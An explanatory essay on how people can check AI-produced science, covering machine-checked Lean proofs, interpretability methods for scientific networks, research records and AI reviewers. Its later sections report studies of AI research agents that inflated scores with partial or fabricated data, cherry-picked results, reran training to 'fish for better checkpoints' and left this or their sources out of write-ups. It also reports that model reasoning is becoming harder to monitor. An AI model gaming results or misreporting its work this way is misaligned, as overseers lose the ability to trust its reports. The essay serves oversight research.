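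The Lean code has 17 million lines in 175,187 files. But *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two short files contain the full statement of what is to be proved. The other files contain the argument, which Lean's kernel can check.

Volunteers confirmed the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

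1. Experts had already examined the statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib before the proof existed.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file of raw proof steps.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

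The fourth check guards against faults in the kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such faults in 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He had not seen an agent try this unless somebody had asked it to, but he and Claude responded to the worry by building con-leche, a checker with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

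De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this guarantee assumes ordinary set theory is consistent, and that the software used to build con-leche could still contain bugs. A second version in another programming language reduces that risk, because the same bug is unlikely to affect both.

The checks can also take a lot of computing power. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had first isolated the code from the rest of his computer, because unfamiliar AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

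Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they have only begun to understand why. One early guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides the argument into 14 parts. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

### Proofs about physical theories

Lean can check what follows from a physical theory, but not whether the theory is true. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius a and gravity weakens with distance to the power n. The pull k/aⁿ, where k is a constant, must equal the acceleration needed to keep the planet on its circle, 4π²a/P². Rearranging gives

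P² = (4π²/k) × aⁿ⁺¹.

If n is 2, P² is proportional to a³, which is Kepler's third law. If n is 1.5, as in one of the altered worlds that Zheng and colleagues used to test AI agents, P² is proportional to a^2.5. Lean would accept both derivations, and only observation can show which law is right.

The proof still makes the observation more useful. If Lean has checked the derivation and a planet does not move as the theory predicts, astronomers can rule out a mistake in the algebra and concentrate on the measurements and the assumptions, such as a circular orbit or the absence of other planets.

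Cornelio and colleagues give two reasons why this approach cannot cover science as a whole. Scientists have no agreed set of axioms to start from, since even quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are inconsistent with each other. Somebody also has to translate each claim into formal language, which can introduce errors. Biologists would find it especially hard to write axioms for a cell, because they do not yet know all of its parts or how those parts interact.

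### Which check fits which claim

| Check | What it establishes | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind prediction | The system is accurate, and perhaps calibrated, in conditions like those tested | New measurements. These arrive every day for weather, but each new protein structure takes laboratory work | Rare cases and new conditions |
| Certificate | An object has a stated property | Often only minutes, once somebody has found the object | Cases that the object does not cover, such as the Jacobian conjecture in two dimensions |
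| Machine-checked proof | A theorem follows from stated assumptions | Writing the whole argument as code, computing time, and expert time to read the statement | Mistakes in the statement or definitions, and false assumptions about the world |

A person can confirm a result with any of these checks without learning why it is true. Confirmation may be enough for someone who only wants to use a mathematical theorem. Relying on it alone is riskier for a claim about nature, because the person may have to decide whether the claim still holds in untested conditions.

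If an AI model forecasts heat beyond anything on record anywhere, forecasters cannot run a blind test beforehand, and no certificate or proof can show that the heat will arrive. They can still compare the forecast with one from a physics-based model, whose equations do not depend on past records. If the two disagree, they know that at least one is wrong, but they may have to issue a warning before they find out which.

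## Can the model or the research record be inspected instead?

When an AI forecast and a physics-based forecast disagree, it would help to know how the AI model reached its answer. Nobody can learn this by reading millions of weights, but researchers can sometimes work out what a part of the network does. An overseer can also examine the research behind a claim, including the attempts that failed.

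### Networks with one job

Scientists can keep the equation they know and use a network only for the part they cannot write down. For example, a pendulum's speed v might change as

dv/dt = −5 sin θ + N(θ, v),

where θ is the pendulum's angle and N is a network that supplies the friction. A reader who cannot interpret the weights of N still knows that its output is an acceleration, that it should oppose the motion, and that it should be zero when the pendulum is not moving.

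Vinuesa and colleagues count such a network as partly explained. Their example is a network that supplies only the Reynolds stresses, which describe how turbulent fluctuations push on the average flow.

However, the network may learn more than the effect it is named for. Suppose the true equation is dv/dt = −5 sin θ − 0.25v, but the scientist has measured the pendulum's length slightly wrong and writes −4.8 sin θ. Training will then push N towards −0.25v − 0.2 sin θ, which is friction plus a correction for the mistake. The predictions will be excellent, but N will no longer represent only friction. A reviewer can discover this by running N with v = 0 and θ = 90 degrees, where it gives −0.2 instead of zero. If the scientist had given N only the speed as an input, N could not have corrected for the mistake, and the predictions would have been visibly worse.

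Chemists use a network in this way in density functional theory, the standard method for calculating the energies of molecules. The theory is exact except for one term, the exchange-correlation energy, for which nobody has a usable exact formula. In 2025 Microsoft researchers presented Skala, a network that calculates only this term. Its predictions of the energy needed to separate a small molecule into atoms were accurate to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole, the usual target in chemistry.

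Accurate energies do not prove that such a network has the exchange-correlation term right, because an error in a molecule can cancel the same error in its separate atoms. A hydrogen atom is a stricter test because it has only one electron. The theory's other terms include 8.5 electronvolts of repulsion between that electron and itself, which the exchange-correlation energy must cancel by being exactly −8.5 electronvolts. Many approximations written by people miss this value slightly. A reviewer can run the test in minutes because the network has such a specific task.

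### Attribution scores

Most scientific networks perform broader tasks, and researchers often study them with attribution scores, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. SHAP, a widely used method, divides the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for splitting a reward among players who earned it together.

Suppose a network has learned that a planet's period in years is √(a³/M), where a is the size of its orbit in astronomical units and M is the mass of its star in solar masses. A planet with a = 4 and M = 4 has a period of four years. The baseline is the Earth, with a = 1, M = 1 and a period of one year. SHAP changes the inputs one at a time from the Earth's values to the planet's, in every possible order, and averages each input's effects.

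| Order | Effect of changing a | Effect of changing M |
|---|---|---|
| a first | +7 (from 1 to 8 years) | −4 (from 8 to 4 years) |
| M first | +3.5 (from 0.5 to 4 years) | −0.5 (from 1 to 0.5 years) |
| **Average (SHAP score)** | **+5.25** | **−2.25** |

The scores add up to the three-year difference between the planets. They correctly show that the wider orbit lengthens the period and the heavier star shortens it, but a reader cannot recover the formula from them. They also depend on the baseline. If the baseline planet orbits the Sun at a = 4, the orbit's score is zero because both orbits are the same size.

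With 20 inputs, an exact calculation needs about a million combinations, so researchers normally use approximations. Vinuesa and colleagues describe one that can score hundreds of millions of points in a fluid. They report that researchers used such scores to train a controller that reduces drag in turbulent flow. Rewarding the controller for weakening the structures responsible for the drag worked better than rewarding it for reducing the drag directly. This is good evidence that the scores identified structures that matter in the flow, but weaker evidence that they correctly describe how the scored network made its predictions.

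A common test of that second point resets one input to its baseline value and measures how much the prediction changes. If the scores are faithful to the network, resetting the input with the highest score should have the largest effect. But in the planetary example, resetting the orbit's size, a, changes the period from 4 years to 0.5, a difference of 3.5, while resetting the star's mass, M, changes it to 8, a difference of 4. The test ranks M first and SHAP ranks a first, although both calculations are exact. SHAP averages an input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs can be changed from their baselines, while the test measures only the effect of changing that input last. A reviewer therefore has to decide which effect matters before treating a disagreement as an error.

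Resetting inputs can also create impossible cases. If a researcher replaces the winds in a hurricane with average winds but leaves the very low pressure, the network processes weather unlike anything in its training data. Vinuesa and colleagues warn that explanations can be illusory and say researchers should test whether the explanations are faithful and stable.

### Readable features inside a weather model

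GraphCast, the AI weather model, represents the globe with 40,962 points and stores 512 numbers at each point in every layer. A single number usually responds to many unrelated things. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rebuilds the 512 numbers at each point by adding together at most 32 patterns, called features, from a set of 4,096.

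They compare this with SINDy, which also selects a few terms from a long list. But people write SINDy's list, so they know what every term means, whereas the autoencoder learns its own list and people have to work out what its terms mean afterwards.

One feature was active around tropical cyclones in all the major ocean basins. MacMillan and Ouellette scored how well it identified the areas that experts and volunteers had marked as cyclones, with 1 for a perfect match. The feature scored 0.48, while the best of the original 512 numbers scored 0.01.

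The feature could still have been a superficial detector of spinning air, so the researchers changed its strength inside GraphCast during a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. Strengthening the feature made the forecast storm stronger, and weakening it made the storm weaker. The storm kept roughly the same path, and for moderate changes its winds and pressure stayed in the balance expected around a real hurricane. When the researchers raised the feature by half, the storm became unphysically strong.

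This tests faithfulness better than a correlation does, because the forecast changed as we would expect from the feature's label. But GraphCast may also use other features to forecast cyclones. MacMillan and Ouellette add that the realistic balance might come from later layers repairing the altered numbers rather than from anything the feature represents.

They also ran a control on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. Its features followed daily and yearly cycles too, because the weather data do. A feature that switches on every summer is therefore no evidence that the network learned about seasons in training. The trained network's features looked more closely related to weather, but the researchers judged this by eye.

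In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast, changing only the random starting point. The individual cyclone features differed each time. The best feature's typical match with the cyclones' positions ranged from 0.35 to 0.51, and its lead over the second-best ranged from 0.03 to 0.31. The overall arrangement recurred, with several features carrying information about a cyclone's position and some of them also following its pressure pattern. A reviewer who identifies "the cyclone feature" from one analysis may therefore be describing a result of the autoencoder's training as much as a property of GraphCast.

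The match also varied during a storm's life. For Hurricane Dorian in 2019, the leading feature of one autoencoder reached 0.85 when the storm was intense but was weak and incomplete while it was forming. An overseer using this feature as an alarm would find it least helpful early on, when a warning is most useful.

Feature searches can also produce far more features than anyone can interpret. In *Sparse probes and murky physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) examined Walrus, a network with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers that simulates many kinds of fluids and similar systems. Their autoencoder had 22,528 features for a single layer. To find the important ones, they compared each feature's activity with the flow's enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid is spinning.

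The best feature had a correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy, but about a tenth of all the features passed the threshold for a meaningful correlation. That threshold was probably too low, because the researchers set it by shuffling the enstrophy values in time. Shuffling removes gradual trends, and two unrelated quantities can correlate strongly just because both drift steadily. The features did not match the standard ways of breaking down a flow, and some changed their behaviour completely from one moment to the next. A physicist who spent a minute on each feature that passed would need nearly 40 hours for one quantity in one of the network's 40 blocks.

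Looking for features is more practical when a reviewer has a specific question, such as whether GraphCast's forecasts depend on an internal signal for cyclones. It is a poor way to find out everything a network has learned.

### What a research record adds

Even a complete explanation of a model or formula does not show how many others the researchers tried. A reader who sees only the final one cannot tell whether it passed on the first attempt or did best by luck among thousands. To find out, the reader needs the research record: the data, the code, the rejected hypotheses and the reasons for the main choices.

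The symbolic regression system in *AutoSR* builds such a record as it searches. For each attempt, one AI agent proposes a formula and saves its reasoning, code, results and failed tests. A second agent repeats the key calculations, checks for hidden constants and broken requirements, and adds a review and a score. A later attempt can build on an earlier one and use its record, but not the records of competing lines of research, so different explanations can develop separately.

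At the end, the system writes a report on the leading formula, with its evidence and limitations. It also groups the formulas into families, shows how the search moved between them and presents the next four candidates. This gives readers some of the benefit of PySR's list of rival formulas, along with the reasons for preferring one.

Besides the six rearranged textbook equations, the system recovered three formulas from cosmology and astroparticle physics that 12 published programs had failed to find. But nobody has tested whether its reports are accurate or help readers find mistakes, which matters most for oversight. The agents also write much of the record, so parts of it are claims that need checking too.

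Most AI research systems release less than this. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 working systems, mostly for research on AI itself. They found that 83 per cent released their code, but only 38 per cent released the random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices) or logs needed to reproduce a run. The same share reported a method for checking that a result was new. Two people classifying the same systems agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files, so the novelty figure is less certain.

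Good records are possible. Ding and colleagues point out that the laboratory robot Adam, which studied yeast genes in the 2000s, recorded its hypotheses and the origin of its results in a form that other programs could read.

### When the paper and the runs disagree

A well-written paper can hide a problem that is obvious in the research record. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two AI systems that do machine-learning research and write papers about it. In one experiment, the researchers secretly made 20 or 30 per cent of the test answers wrong, so an honest method could score only about 80 or 70 per cent.

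One of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, reported scores of 100 per cent in three of its 20 runs and 97 per cent in another. The logs and code showed that it had used only part of the data or made up its own, which the papers did not always disclose. A reader who did not know about the wrong answers would have had no reason to doubt a perfect score.

The researchers also gave each system five candidate projects and asked which it would report. They then swapped the scores so that the project with the worst training and validation results had the best final test result. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that project before the swap, but chose it 49 per cent of the time afterwards. Choosing a project for its test result makes a method look good when the result was only luck.

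Newer models have also misled readers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and Fable 5's did not help.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. If scores vary by about 1 point from run to run, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the typical run, even if the method does nothing. The transcripts show that both models knew the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them.

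The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, did better by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably seen in training. It searched the code for the method's name but did not mention it in its write-up. Owen and Bye say the write-ups left out facts a reader needed, though they were not directly untrue. Owen and Bye had to check every result against the runs, which reduces the time that AI research saves.

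The model's reasoning revealed the problem here. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that such reasoning is becoming a less reliable record, because models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and can better control what their written reasoning shows. Logs that the surrounding software makes automatically, such as a list of every training run and its score, do not depend on what the model writes.

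### AI reviewers

People cannot read research records as fast as AI systems produce them. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) studied a system that wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours. If a careful review of one paper takes a working day, one person would need about eight months to review those 17 days of output.

Pal and Mueller's software helps people choose what to read by displaying automated review scores, common weaknesses and how novel each paper seems. It does not check the papers' claims. The scores do little to narrow the choice, since about three-quarters of the 103 papers Pal and Mueller analysed scored between 5 and 6.

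Luo and colleagues tested whether an AI reviewer could find flaws in the research itself. For each of four kinds of flaw, they collected 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. The researchers planted some of the flaws themselves. The table shows how often the reviewer caught each flaw and how often it wrongly reported one.

| Flaw | Caught, paper only | False alarms, paper only | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
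|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of test problems | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of measure | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best result | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

The reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did about as well as chance when it had only the paper. It did much better when it also had the logs and code, and Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require both for AI-generated research. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a 2025 model, so current models may do better.

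Even so, false alarms take up a lot of time when flaws are uncommon. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 papers have a flaw. At the average rates with logs and code, the reviewer would catch 78 of the flawed papers and wrongly flag 270 sound ones. A person would have to check all 348, fewer than a quarter of which had a flaw. The reviewer would miss the other 22 flawed papers.

A second AI reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each misses a fifth of the errors independently, both will miss only 4 per cent, but if they miss the same fifth, the second adds nothing. Similar models do share mistakes. For example, all fourteen models that Huang and colleagues tested failed to find the complete law in the altered Beer–Lambert problem. One of those models would probably have approved another's answer if asked to review it.

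*AutoSR* acknowledges this risk, because its proposing and reviewing agents may have learned the same things in training. But it can give the reviewer data that the proposer never saw. This makes the review more independent than new instructions would, since a formula that fits the new data badly will fail even if both agents rate it plausible.

### Repeating the work

Replication is slower than review but relies less on anyone's judgement. The simplest kind is rerunning the same code on the same data with the same seed. This shows whether the record is complete and produces the reported result, but it also repeats any mistake in the code. Running the method with new seeds would expose the inflated scores in Epoch AI's experiment, because the lucky runs would not keep recurring. This takes much less work than repeating the whole project, since the replicator needs to run only the final method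 and the baseline.

A stronger replication uses new code and new data. A team that writes its own program from the description is less likely to repeat a coding error, and new measurements can reveal a fault in the original data. But if the same AI model writes both programs, it may make the same wrong assumption twice.

Experts who have already worked on a question are especially useful reviewers, but few questions have such experts available. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agents attempted the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' own authors, who had already spent a long time on the same problems, judged the results. The agents completed the engineering, but the authors rejected both results.

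When there are too few reviewers to check every paper, they can still audit a random sample. If a tenth of the 166 papers had a serious flaw, a person who examined 20 at random would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. That would take one working month instead of eight. The audit would show how far to trust the system in general, but anyone who wanted to rely on one of the other 146 papers would still have to check it.
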